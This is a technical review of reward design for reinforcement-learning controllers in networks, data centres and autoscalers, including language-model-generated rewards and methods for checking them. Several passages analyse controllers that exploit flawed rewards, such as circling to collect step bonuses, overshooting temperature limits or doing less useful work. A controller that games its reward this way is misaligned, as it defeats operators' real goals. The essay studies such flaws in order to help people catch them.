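Another advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that the learned controller can end up better than the operator, who may recognise a well-run week without knowing how to produce one. But operators can only judge what the summaries show them. If two weekly summaries show only response times and costs, the operator's choice won't reflect a risk in one of those weeks of losing confirmed orders in a crash.

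*Human-in-the-loop* (2025) presents a controller that uses preference feedback while a system is running and allows for the time the system takes to settle after a change. A controller for a web service also needs to allow for this delay, because an operator who rates a new setting while the old queue is still clearing is rating the effects of the old setting.

The number of comparisons can be large. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), the learning algorithms trained preference models for simulated physical tasks on 100,000 comparisons drawn from 500 recorded runs. The preference in each task was already known, so a program could make the comparisons. An operator who took 30 seconds over each would need about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. Learning a reward with three or four weights should take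 far fewer comparisons than training the neural networks in that experiment, particularly if the system selects informative ones.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to several goals. Each comparison comes with a list of weights, and the teacher judges which of two short runs is better under those weights or calls it a tie. From these answers the algorithm learns a separate reward for each goal, and it trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input. They tested it on standard benchmarks, on highway driving and on an energy system that must balance equipment life, battery cycles and the cost of buying power. In the energy and driving tests, the policy outperformed a controller trained on the true reward.

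That result is possible because a learned reward can be easier to train on than the true one, so a controller with limited training may get further with it. The comparison required a true reward to measure against, which real operators don't have. The teacher must also judge which of two runs is better when, for example, cost has a weight of 0.7 and equipment life 0.3. People who find such weights hard to interpret when writing a reward will probably find them hard to apply when comparing runs. Mu and colleagues prove that optimising the learned reward gives the best policy if the reward matches the teacher's preferences perfectly. If the match is imperfect, the learned reward has the usual problems of a proxy.

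### Tests on networks and power grids

The recent experiment closest to managing a computer system is *ARM-IRL*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Sahu, Venkataramanan and Macwan (2025) learn a single measure of resilience from an expert's actions instead of combining many measures with fixed weights. They argue that one hand-written cost function may miss things grid operators care about, such as reliability, security and the environment.

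One task is to keep data flowing through a network of six or eight routers while an attacker floods some of them with traffic. The controller observes how many packets each router drops and how busy each link is, then chooses where routers send data next. An episode ends when enough packets reach their destination, so shorter episodes are better. A second task is to restore power to critical users, such as hospitals, by switching lines in a distribution grid. The third combines the two on a standard test grid with 123 connection points.

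Sahu and colleagues use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two models together. The first is the controller, which chooses actions, and the second learns to distinguish those actions from an expert's. The second model's output determines the controller's reward, which increases as the controller's actions become harder to tell apart from the expert's. They report that the learned reward led to faster restoration of critical loads than conventional reinforcement learning did.

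This is evidence that expert examples can provide a better training signal than a simple hand-written reward. It's much weaker evidence that the method can discover what operators value, because the demonstrations came from a heuristic, a rule-based program that the researchers supplied. The program's goal was known from the start, and the test measured how quickly the controller reached it. Unlike a program, operators can also get tired, change their priorities before a holiday or leave proposals unanswered.

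*From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes a system for managing telecommunications networks that searches for preference weights without asking anyone to compare outcomes. Each service has its own list of weights, which add up to 1. The system tries a set of weights, measures the result and uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next set. It looks for the weights that do best on one overall objective while keeping other measures within limits. As with MAMO, which adjusted its weight to hold rejections below 5%, the operator doesn't have to choose weights, but someone still has to state the objective and the limits. Many operators would most naturally state them in ordinary language, and a language model can turn such a statement into a draft reward.

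## Can a language model write the reward from plain requirements?

An engineer can describe a service's purpose to a language model, ask for a reward function and have working code within seconds. It takes longer to find out whether the code expresses that purpose, so most recent systems put the model in a loop:

1. The operator writes the requirements in text, along with a description of the metrics the controller can observe.
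2. The language model writes several candidate reward functions as program code.
3. A learning algorithm trains a controller on each candidate, usually in a simulator.
4. A program measures the trained controllers against the requirements and picks the best.
5. The language model receives the results and writes new candidates.

Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026), in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, put the problem in one line:

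$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} F\big(\mathcal{T}(r)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(r)$ is the controller trained on reward $r$, and the fitness function $F$ scores that controller. The language model writes $r$, but somebody still has to supply $F$.

Separating the two helps because $F$ doesn't have to guide learning step by step. For example, a month's 99th-percentile latency is awkward as a per-step reward, but a program can calculate it at the end of a simulated month and use it to choose between candidates.

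### Reward Copilot

Tandon, Mishra and colleagues at Microsoft presented an early version for computer systems in a 2024 workshop paper, *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*. Eureka, an earlier loop designed mainly for simulated robots, requires $F$, which they argue is as hard for operators to write as the reward. Reward Copilot instead takes a specification that lists metrics, with an acceptable range and a rank for each.

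The language model writes ten candidate reward functions per round. A program trains a controller on each one and checks the controller repeatedly, scoring each check 1 if the controller violates no requirement and 0 otherwise. Candidates with an average score above 0.7 pass. The researchers call this an informal feasibility certificate, but a controller can pass while violating a requirement in 29 of 100 checks.

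The remaining candidates play a round-robin tournament. In each match, the program compares two candidates on the top-ranked metric, and one wins if it is better by a set margin. If neither wins, the program compares them on the next metric. The program then returns the overall winner to the language model with a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training.

An operator who ranks metrics doesn't have to choose weights, but the margin can leave the tournament without a winner. Suppose the margin is 10% and throughput ranks above latency.

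| Candidate | Requests per second | p99 latency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10 ms |
| B | 10,800 | 12 ms |
| C | 11,600 | 14 ms |

A beats B and B beats C on latency, because the throughputs in each pair are within 10% of each other. C beats A on throughput. Each candidate wins once, and the published algorithm has no rule for ties.

The systems test used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. The controller adjusted four settings, including the memory limit, to process a standard workload faster. The specification contained a single requirement, a mean throughput of at least 9,500 requests per second. The language model produced this reward:

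$$r = \frac{\text{requests per second}}{100} - \text{error replies}$$

The penalty for errors is a sensible addition that wasn't in the specification. However, the code reads a counter that normally runs from the moment the Redis server starts. Unless the test environment resets this counter, one early error lowers every later reward by as much as losing 100 requests per second.

A bigger gap is that the specification omits latency, memory efficiency and data persistence, which Tandon and colleagues name among the competing goals in tuning Redis. One of the four settings matters only when Redis discards old records to free memory. A request for a discarded record gets an empty reply, not an error, so the request still counts as useful work under both the reward and the throughput requirement.

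The ranking method also had nothing to trade off in the Redis test, which used a single metric. Only the other task, balancing a pole on a simulated cart, had several metrics.

Tandon and colleagues report that Reward Copilot's rewards were similar in quality to Eureka's, but that its controllers met the specifications much more often. That difference is unsurprising, because only Reward Copilot used the specifications to select candidates. On Redis, it also outperformed a human-written reward that combined throughput and latency. But the specification ignored latency, so the human-written reward may have done worse because it also favored low latency, which most operators want.

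### DCoPilot: one reward for many contracts

A data centre's cooling requirements change whenever the operator installs servers or agrees a new temperature limit with a tenant. To avoid retraining the controller each time, *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates one reward that takes the target temperature as a parameter, then prepares controllers in advance for a range of targets and server loads.

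The operator states the objective in a sentence, such as "minimize cooling power consumption while maintaining the air temperature of data hall A". GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model several generations old, writes five candidate rewards per round for five rounds. The system trains controllers with each candidate under the four combinations of lowest or highest server load and lowest or highest limits. It ranks the candidates by how far the controllers violate the SLA and how efficiently they use power or water, then shows the best ones to the language model.

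A separate controller is then trained with the winning reward for each of many combinations of load and target. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, learns from recordings of these controllers. When the operator enters a new load and target within the trained range, the hypernetwork immediately produces a suitable controller.

A simpler alternative is a single policy that takes the load and target as inputs, like the preference-conditioned policies described earlier. On combinations of load and target not used in training, that policy had an average temperature error of 1.22°C, compared with 0.31°C for the hypernetwork.

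The next table gives the results for a single server room. Violation is the average number of degrees outside the permitted band. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total power divided by the power the servers use, so a PUE of 1.63 means cooling and other overheads add 63% to the servers' power use.

| Method | Violation | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes a conventional controller | 0.05°C | 1.75 |
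| Language model chooses every action | 5.90°C | 1.60 |
| Generated reward, trained for one specification | 1.18°C | 1.72 |
| DCoPilot without feedback from the extremes | 1.42°C | 1.73 |
| DCoPilot | 0.01°C | 1.63 |

DCoPilot kept temperature violations below 0.2°C in all five tasks. Testing at the extremes reduced violations in four of them, but in the fifth, which was about saving water, violations were lower without it, at 0.07°C against 0.18°C. The conventional controller came closer to DCoPilot than the other methods did, with violations of at most 0.36°C. It used more power than DCoPilot in the first room, but in a second room the two were nearly equal, with a PUE of 1.69 against 1.68.

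In a simulated 40-day run, the requirements changed on days 14 and 28. DCoPilot's violations stayed below 0.1°C, while those of the controller trained for one specification reached 4°C. That controller spent ten days relearning on the running system after each change. DCoPilot trained beforehand in a simulator, where preparing for eight combinations took 37 minutes in total. Letting the other controller retrain in the simulator too would probably have removed most of the ten-day gap.

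None of the comparison methods used a reward written by an engineer, so the experiments don't show whether the generated reward was better than an expert's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may not match a real plant, that the method doesn't cover changes to the cooling layout, and that the reward only discourages violations. They recommend adding a separate safety layer, as real cooling deployments do.

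### What the printed reward pays for

Li and colleagues print one generated reward as an example for the single-room task, without identifying it as the winner. It amounts to

$$r = 1 - \frac{|T - T^*|}{5} - 0.5 \times \frac{P}{100{,}000}$$

cut off at −1 and 1. Here $T$ is the room's air temperature, $T^*$ the target, and $P$ the total power of the servers, air conditioning, chiller and pumps.

A deviation of one degree lowers the reward by 0.2, and so do 40,000 units of power. If power is in watts, as the divisor suggests, one degree is worth 40 kW. One of the paper's examples is a hall with 80 kW of servers, where a PUE of 1.63 implies about 50 kW of overhead. The controller would let the temperature drift by a degree only if that saved four-fifths of the overhead. It therefore works mostly as a thermostat, and power matters only in choosing between ways to hold the target. (If power is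 in kilowatts, one degree is worth 40 megawatts and the power term does almost nothing.)

The formula also penalises a room for being too cold as much as for being too hot. Suppose a contract sets a maximum of 25°C and the operator enters 25 as the target. A room at 26°C breaches the contract, while a room at 24°C only wastes some power, which the reward already penalises separately. Yet the formula subtracts 0.2 in both cases. Because the warmer room normally needs less cooling, the total reward is higher at 26°C than at 24°C. A controller that can't hold exactly 25°C therefore gets more reward by letting the room go over the contract's limit than by keeping it under.

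A penalty for cold makes sense if the contract also sets a minimum temperature, but the penalty should start at that minimum. The word "maintaining" in the operator's sentence doesn't settle whether the contract sets one. The measure used to rank the candidates might not reveal the problem either, because it also uses a band with a lower bound and counts degrees below that bound the same as degrees above the upper one.

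The operator asked for low cooling power, but $P$ includes the servers' own power. This does little harm in the paper's task, where the controller sets only the air temperature and fan speed. But if engineers reused the reward for a controller that can also postpone jobs or send them to another site, it could raise its reward by doing less of the data centre's work. Removing 20 kW of computing and 10 kW of the overhead that goes with it would raise the reward by 0.15, as much as bringing the room three-quarters of a degree closer to its target.

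PUE would move the other way. If server power falls from 80 to 60 kW and overhead from 50 to 40 kW, PUE worsens from 1.63 to 1.67, so selecting candidates by PUE would count against this controller. Neither measure counts completed jobs, so PUE can also improve when servers use power on useless work.

The cut-off at −1 causes another problem at larger sites. If power is in watts, a total of 400 kW brings the reward down to −1 even at the perfect temperature. The paper mentions a hall whose heat load grows from 700 to 900 kW. Every action there would score −1, so the controller would have nothing to learn from.

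An engineer can find all of these problems by reading fewer than thirty lines of code. A current language model would probably avoid some of them and could help review the code, but it would still have to guess what "maintaining" means unless the operator explained it.

Some systems compute the reward with a neural network, so an operator has no code to read and can find out how the network trades one goal for another only by testing it on examples. *RAGAM-AI* (Chari, Vardakas and colleagues, 2026) has a language model score the allocation of resources on small servers near users, and combines its scores with a hand-written formula. A small neural network later imitates the combined reward to reduce the computing load. Processor allocations differed from demand by 23.7%, compared with 28.6% for a standard learner, while latency costs fell by only 0.3%. The language model may not have caused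 these improvements, because the new system used several controllers and the standard learner used one.

### Generated rewards against expert ones

Casas and colleagues compared generated rewards with an expert's. Their system, LARGE, used either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 to write the reward for controllers that route data between 140 simulated satellites. The Opus reward was more elaborate than the expert's. For example, it ranked each neighbouring satellite against the others and added a penalty for every hop.

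The search stopped as soon as a candidate delivered more data per second than the expert reward in a 0.2-second simulated run. Both language models produced such a candidate by the third round. The researchers then trained new controllers on the two winning rewards for one second and tested them for 12 seconds while the satellites moved. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Reward | Data delivered (megabits per second) | Delay |
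|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1,452 | 85.7 ms |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 | 85.1 ms |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 | 88.4 ms |

The search chose both rewards because they beat the expert's, but in the longer test they delivered 3% and 9% less. Individual runs varied too much for either difference to be conclusive. This variation also means a candidate can easily beat the expert's reward in a short run by luck, and a search that stops at the first such result is especially likely to choose a lucky candidate. Still, coming this close to the expert's reward after three rounds is useful for an operator who has no expert.

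*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers small grid worlds and simulated robots. A grid-world task might be to fetch a key and open a door, so success is easy to check. The table gives success rates for three of the tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | One draft | Revised drafts | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
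| Key in a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Gap in a lava wall | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |

One draft for the key-and-door task gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The controller learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward while completing the task only about 5% of the time. SAIR's bonus for changing the number of replicas carries a similar risk. The loop can detect such cases because it measures success separately from the reward, but its detector also raises false alarms. In a small test on the corridor task, removing the detector raised success from 71% to 100%.

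Revision may help less than the table suggests, because the revised drafts benefited from a list of common mistakes that the single draft didn't have. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same advice, none of six comparisons across three language models showed a reliable difference. Generating four rewards and keeping the best also worked about as well as revision. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that gives competing methods equal training budgets, similarly found that a combination of simple design choices beat the more elaborate published methods it tested.

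If generating and selecting works this well, the fitness function matters more than the details of the loop. DCoPilot's whole search took only ten requests and about 15,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), so an operator could generate thousands of candidates. But a larger search also fits the candidates more closely to $F$, including any mistakes in it. With the Redis specification, more candidates would probably find better ways to raise throughput, but none would be selected for keeping records available.

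### From a stated intent to weights

Many network researchers use the language model only to turn the operator's stated intent into weights. The designer fixes the metrics and the formula.

*The LLM as a Network Operator* (2025) proposes using a language model to turn an operator's requirements for a mobile network into reward weights on throughput, latency and energy consumption. It translates "Reduce energy consumption during off-peak hours" into the weights 0, 0 and −1. Under those weights, a network scores best by switching off as much equipment as possible, regardless of the effect on users. A colleague given the same instruction wouldn't need to be told that calls must still connect. The weights also omit the restriction to off-peak hours, so another part of the system has to change them when those hours end.

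The proposed reward for each action is the change in the weighted total, $U(s') - U(s)$. In an undiscounted episode these changes cancel, as potential-based hints do, leaving only the difference between the last and first values. A controller could therefore waste energy all night and lose no reward as long as it switched equipment off in the last step. With discounting and no final step, the return is instead a constant plus $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted sum of the later values of $U$, so it ranks policies by their utility throughout the run.

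Intents with two goals leave open how much of one goal to give up for the other. *OmniPlan* (2026), a system for planning networks, reports that its language model often gives both goals the same score in a request such as "maximize bandwidth and minimize latency". The system then breaks the tie by adding a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each weight, and a learned controller adjusts the weights from there. The operator's request therefore doesn't determine the final weights, though they may work well.

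A program can check the form of the model's answer more easily than its meaning. *LLM-based Multi-Criteria Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Efficient 5G UPF Selection* (2026) uses a small language model to set weights for power, latency and traffic when choosing which component of a 5G network carries a user's data. Software checks that the answer has three finite, non-negative weights, returns malformed answers to the model, and rescales valid weights to add up to 1. These checks would still accept a weight of 0.9 on power when the operator had asked for low latency.

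*Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (2026) recommends separating language interpretation from numerical evaluation, constraint checking, and execution. Its controller receives the objective in structured form, so researchers can test its decisions without also testing a language model. The same separation could let an operator review the structured objective before it takes effect.

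### Goal models

Requirements engineers had a way to get from a vague purpose to measurable parts long before language models could write code. A goal model is a tree-shaped diagram with the overall purpose at the top. Each goal branches into smaller ones until every goal at the bottom is something a sensor or program can measure. Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, in *GO4RES*, a 2026 workshop paper, turn such a tree into a reward in four steps:

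1. The developer divides the purpose into sub-goals. An AND branch means that all of them count, and an OR branch means that the best or worst one counts.
2. The developer attaches a formula to each goal at the bottom that converts a measurement into a number from 0 to 1.
3. The developer puts a weight on every branch, with 1 as the default.
4. A program works upwards through the tree. At an AND branch it rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted sum. At an OR branch it takes the smallest or largest weighted value, as the developer specifies.

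The result is normally a penalty to minimise. For the online shop, "serve customers well and cheaply" might branch into good service (weight 3), low cost (1) and stability (1), with good service branching into fast pages and successful requests. If $s$ is the share of slow requests, $f$ the share that fail, $n$ the number of replicas out of a maximum of ten, and $c$ the churn on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is

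$$\frac{3}{5}\left(\frac{s}{2} + \frac{f}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{n}{10} + \frac{1}{5}\,c$$

Every number in the formula has a place in the diagram, so a manager can see which goals the reward includes and object if one is missing. But rescaling the weights when a goal is added can make speed matter less compared with the cost of servers, even if nobody decided that it should. An extra replica adds 0.02 to the penalty, so with a weight of 0.3 on slow requests, it has to cut their share by 6.7 percentage points to be worth running. If the team adds a third sub-goal under good service, that orders are never lost, the weight on slow requests drops to 0.2 and the replica has to cut their share by 10 points.

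Chan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a rover that learns to park and on an antenna for a NASA spacecraft. For the antenna, they work backwards from a published formula to draw the tree, then recover the same formula from it. The examples show that the method can organise a reward, but without training results for either, they don't show whether it leads to better controllers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an expert still has to choose the goals, measures and weights.

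The rover's tree contains a mistake that shows why somebody has to check the logic too. A laser scanner and a radar each measure the distance to obstacles and produce a penalty that grows as an obstacle gets closer. The laser scanner has a weight of 0.3 because it is less reliable in fog. But the OR branch takes the smaller of the two weighted penalties. If the radar detects a wall close by and the laser scanner detects nothing through the fog, the penalty is zero. When both sensors detect the wall equally well, the low weight makes the laser scanner's penalty smaller, so the less trusted sensor still determines the result. The error is easy to find in the diagram, where the branch is labeled "MIN". Changing it to "MAX" fixes both cases.

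## How can an operator tell whether a reward is right?

An operator can catch many faults in a reward before training a controller on it, by using the reward to score behaviour that people already know how to judge. The operator can also train a controller and watch how it behaves, but training is slow, and the controller may behave badly because the learning failed rather than because the reward was wrong.

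### Ranking known episodes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to published research on self-driving cars. One check compares two outcomes that anybody could rank. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. The researchers could calculate both scores for nine published rewards, and seven of them scored the crash higher.

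An operator can do the same with recorded hours of service. The table uses the reward from the replica benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which subtracts 0.01 for each replica and 1 for each step that violates the SLO. The SLO requires p95 latency below 500 ms, and an hour has 240 steps. The hours and the operator's ranking are invented.

| Hour | Total reward | Rank by reward | Operator's rank |
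|---|---|---|---|
| 4 replicas, no violations | −9.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 replicas, no violations | −24.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 replicas, complete outage for 5 minutes | −29.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 replicas, p95 at 510 ms for 10 minutes | −49.6 | 4 | 3 |

The operator minds the outage more than the slightly slow pages, but the reward penalises the outage half as much because the outage has 20 violated steps and the slow pages have 40. The penalty counts violated steps and ignores how bad each violation is, so a heavier weight on violations wouldn't change the ratio.

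Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs of episodes that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a reversed ranking. In the table, five pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. If the compared episodes start from the same conditions, adding potential-based hints to the reward doesn't change the coefficient.

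Changing the discount factor can change how episodes rank. The totals in the table are undiscounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and the outage in the last five minutes of the hour, the hour with the outage scores −5.6 and the hour with ten replicas scores −9.1, which reverses their order. The controller therefore has little reason to prepare for the outage at the start of the hour, though it would still try to prevent it once it was close enough to matter. The operator should rank episodes with the discount factor that training will use.

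In the small simulated world that Muslimani and colleagues used, ranking 12 episodes gave coefficients that correlated highly with those from ranking 1,200. A computer system can go wrong in many more ways, so its operator probably needs to rank more than 12 episodes, and they should differ from one another as much as possible.

The coefficient seems to help people choose between rewards. When eleven practitioners compared pairs of ready-made rewards, they picked the one that trained the better controller 65% of the time if they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time if they also saw the coefficient. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. The six who saw the coefficient wrote rewards whose controllers landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared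 with 20% for the five who didn't. Both groups were very small, and results varied widely within them. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

A single coefficient also doesn't show how serious a disagreement is. Swapping an outage with a slow ten minutes lowers it as much as swapping two hours the operator considers nearly equal. Some participants in the 2025 study complained that the number alone was not informative enough, and most preferred to see a plot of the two rankings as well. The list of disagreements is probably more useful to an operator than the coefficient.

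### How much risk the reward accepts

A reward can put every episode in the right order and still accept far too much risk. Knox and colleagues test for this with a gamble. Let $A$ be a bad outcome, $B$ a safe default and $C$ a good outcome. They look for the probability of success $p$ at which the gamble and the default have the same value:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of a successful drive, $p$, is 5/6, so the reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

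None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

Designers have reason to keep the crash penalty low, since a car that has barely learned to steer crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

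An autoscaler's safe default might be ten replicas that never violate the SLO, which score −0.10 per step in the benchmark. Four replicas lose 0.04 plus the share of steps in violation, so the two choices score the same if four replicas miss the SLO in 6% of steps, or 86 minutes a day. An operator with a 99% objective would probably find that much too lenient. If the operator would pay for ten replicas whenever four would miss the SLO in more than 1% of steps, the violation penalty has to be at least 6 instead of 1.

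### Policies that ought to score badly

Logs only record behaviour that some controller has already tried, so the operator has to invent other behaviours to test the reward on. An autoscaler could always keep one replica, always keep the maximum, refuse every request, or add and remove replicas at every step. With recorded traffic and a rough model of response times, a short program can calculate the reward for each of these without training a controller.

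The benchmark's reward fails two such tests. If the service meets its SLO throughout, switching between four and six replicas at every step scores −0.05 on average, the same as keeping five, because the reward has no term for churn. In an overload that even ten replicas can't handle, keeping one replica scores higher than keeping ten.

If a trained controller does something odd, the operator can take a recorded episode, edit out the odd behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and score both versions. If the edited version scores lower, the reward encourages the behaviour, and Knox and colleagues would suspect a loophole. For example, the autoscaler SAIR gets a bonus for acting during a violation. In the earlier case of a slow database, leaving the service alone scored lower (−1.25) than removing three replicas (−0.58).

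Other faults are visible from reading the formula. A reward may leave out something that matters, or count the same harm twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, so that damage to the car counts under both. In a web service, a request that times out might similarly count as both slow and failed. (The benchmark avoids this by charging 1 for a step in which response time or errors exceed the limit, even if both do.)

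A reward may also encourage a method instead of measuring a result. Of the 19 driving publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used such a reward, for example one for staying in the middle of the lane or for not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but sometimes it is safer to move away from a pedestrian. Rewarding an autoscaler for keeping CPU use near 70% has the same weakness.

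These checks require a fully documented reward. Knox and colleagues looked closely at ten of the publications, and only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end an episode. They had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

There is still no automatic version of these checks. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards apart from the eight manual checks. It says some of them, such as finding out whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, are impractical to do by hand in a complex setting, and proposes programs that generate critical scenarios as a first step. Cloud operators could similarly use a simulator to produce overloads, failed machines and sudden spikes.

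### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Most designers adjust the reward, retrain, look at the behaviour and repeat. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers wanted to know whether a reward tuned for one learning algorithm still works with another.

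Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The controller can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 rewards, after leaving out those that were plainly wrong, and ranked them by how well the controllers did at the real goal during training.

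Changing the discount factor produced an almost unrelated ranking, with rank correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. The researchers also trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written, and the correlations between the algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Noise explains part of this, since each score was an average of only ten training runs. One reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs the gap was smaller but still very large, with averages of roughly 139,000 and 15,000.

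The results for the discount factor and the learning rate have different explanations. The learning rate affects only how the controller learns, so a reward that works at one rate and fails at another is hard to learn from. The discount factor, however, is part of the goal. Suppose the reward per step is 1 when a service is healthy, 0.5 when it is slow and −1 when it is down. A memory leak has made the service slow, and a restart would make it healthy again but take it down for four steps.

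| Discount factor | Return from restarting | Return from staying slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | **92.1** | 50.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | **5.0** |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, even a perfect learner leaves the service slow forever. The three numbers look reasonable and are in the right order, but what the controller should do also depends on the discount factor.

Booth and colleagues saw experts make this kind of mistake. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the grid. Only 47% submitted a reward whose best policy was correct when food and water were at opposite corners. Most participants had scored how good each state was without working out how the scores would add up. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −1 for being both, and 1 for being neither. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water forever, because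 the agent earns 0.3 on most steps there and would risk thirst on the way to the food.

Many participants also discarded a better reward than the one they kept. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms, while their final choice scored about 1,000.

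The evidence comes from one toy problem, so the percentages won't carry over to autoscaling. But the toy problem was easier than autoscaling, and the participants knew exactly what they were trying to achieve. An operator who changes the algorithm, the discount factor or the step length should repeat the checks, even if the reward is unchanged.

Knox and colleagues still allow the designer to make some changes to the reward after watching a controller. If the designer learns something about the goal from the controller's behaviour, for instance that refused requests matter, the reward should change. If the designer only wants the algorithm to score better, the change belongs in a separate hint or in the algorithm's settings.

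### Six algorithms against one threshold rule

A reward can pass all these checks and still produce a controller that isn't worth running. To find out, the operator needs a baseline, and the natural one is the rule already in use. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, that rule was the Kubernetes autoscaler's formula. They trained each of six learning algorithms five times, from different random starting points, on traffic that drifted up and down, then tested every controller on all six traffic patterns without retraining.

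The rule was the cheapest usable controller on all six patterns. The next table lists violations and costs relative to the rule, for the rule and the two learning algorithms with the best overall results.

| Traffic | Rule: violations | PPO: extra cost, violations | SAC: extra cost, violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 41%, 0 | 64%, 0 |
| Regular cycle | 0 | 36%, 0 | 60%, 0 |
| Steady rise | 0 | 18%, 0 | 30%, 0 |
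| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 43%, 19.1 | 86%, 18.9 |
| Wandering | 10.8 | 13%, 12.6 | 28%, 1.9 |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 24%, 13.7 | 48%, 8.1 |

On the first four patterns, both learned controllers cost more than the rule and offer no benefit in return. This includes the sudden spike, where, according to the paper's abstract, the rule trails the best learned controllers. The differences in violations there are well within the variation between training runs, but they don't favour the learned controllers. The case for a learned controller depends on the results for wandering and bursty traffic.

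On bursty traffic, PPO scores clearly better than the rule under the written reward. It ran about half a replica more, which lowers its total reward by 1.3 over 240 steps, but it had 16 fewer violations, which raises the total by 16 if each violation is one step. Zhang and colleagues also combine cost and violations into a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On this pattern the rule gets 0.18, PPO 0.04 and SAC 0.00. The cheapest controller on all six patterns is therefore not always the best by the reward, and an operator who mainly fears violations could reasonably prefer the learned controllers.

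It's unclear, though, what the violation figures measure. The paper defines them as steps in violation, but some exceed the length of the run. The rule's average of 10.8 can't be a count of steps either, because the paper reports no variation between its five runs, and five identical counts would average to a whole number. The figures must come from some other calculation that the paper doesn't explain, perhaps a sum that weights violations by severity. The ranking of the controllers may well still hold, but an operator shouldn't use these figures in a financial calculation.

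The cost figures also have a smaller problem. At the stated price, one replica should cost $2.40 over a run, but the paper reports $0.0011. The percentages in the table are still sound because the reported costs are proportional to the average number of replicas.

Zhang and colleagues call their rule "calibrated" because it uses realistic production settings, including a target of 70% CPU use. They tested no other target. An operator willing to spend 24% more could lower the target to about 57%, which would leave more spare capacity for bursts. Without comparing PPO with that version of the rule, we can't tell how much of the 54% reduction in violations comes from learning and how much from running more replicas.

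### How a lead of 965 became 23

The comparator made an even larger difference in the study by Khilji and colleagues, who re-tested the job schedulers DeepRM and Decima and the container autoscaler by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini. Before testing, they registered nine predictions that a learned controller would do worse than its comparator under a particular disturbance. The disturbances were delayed readings, a workload with more very large jobs or very slow requests, and small deliberate errors in what the learned controller observes. They compared the two controllers in 30 matched runs for each prediction.

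Seven of the nine predictions were wrong. Khilji and colleagues examined why and found that several of the comparators had failed, so the result is less favorable to learned controllers than it looks.

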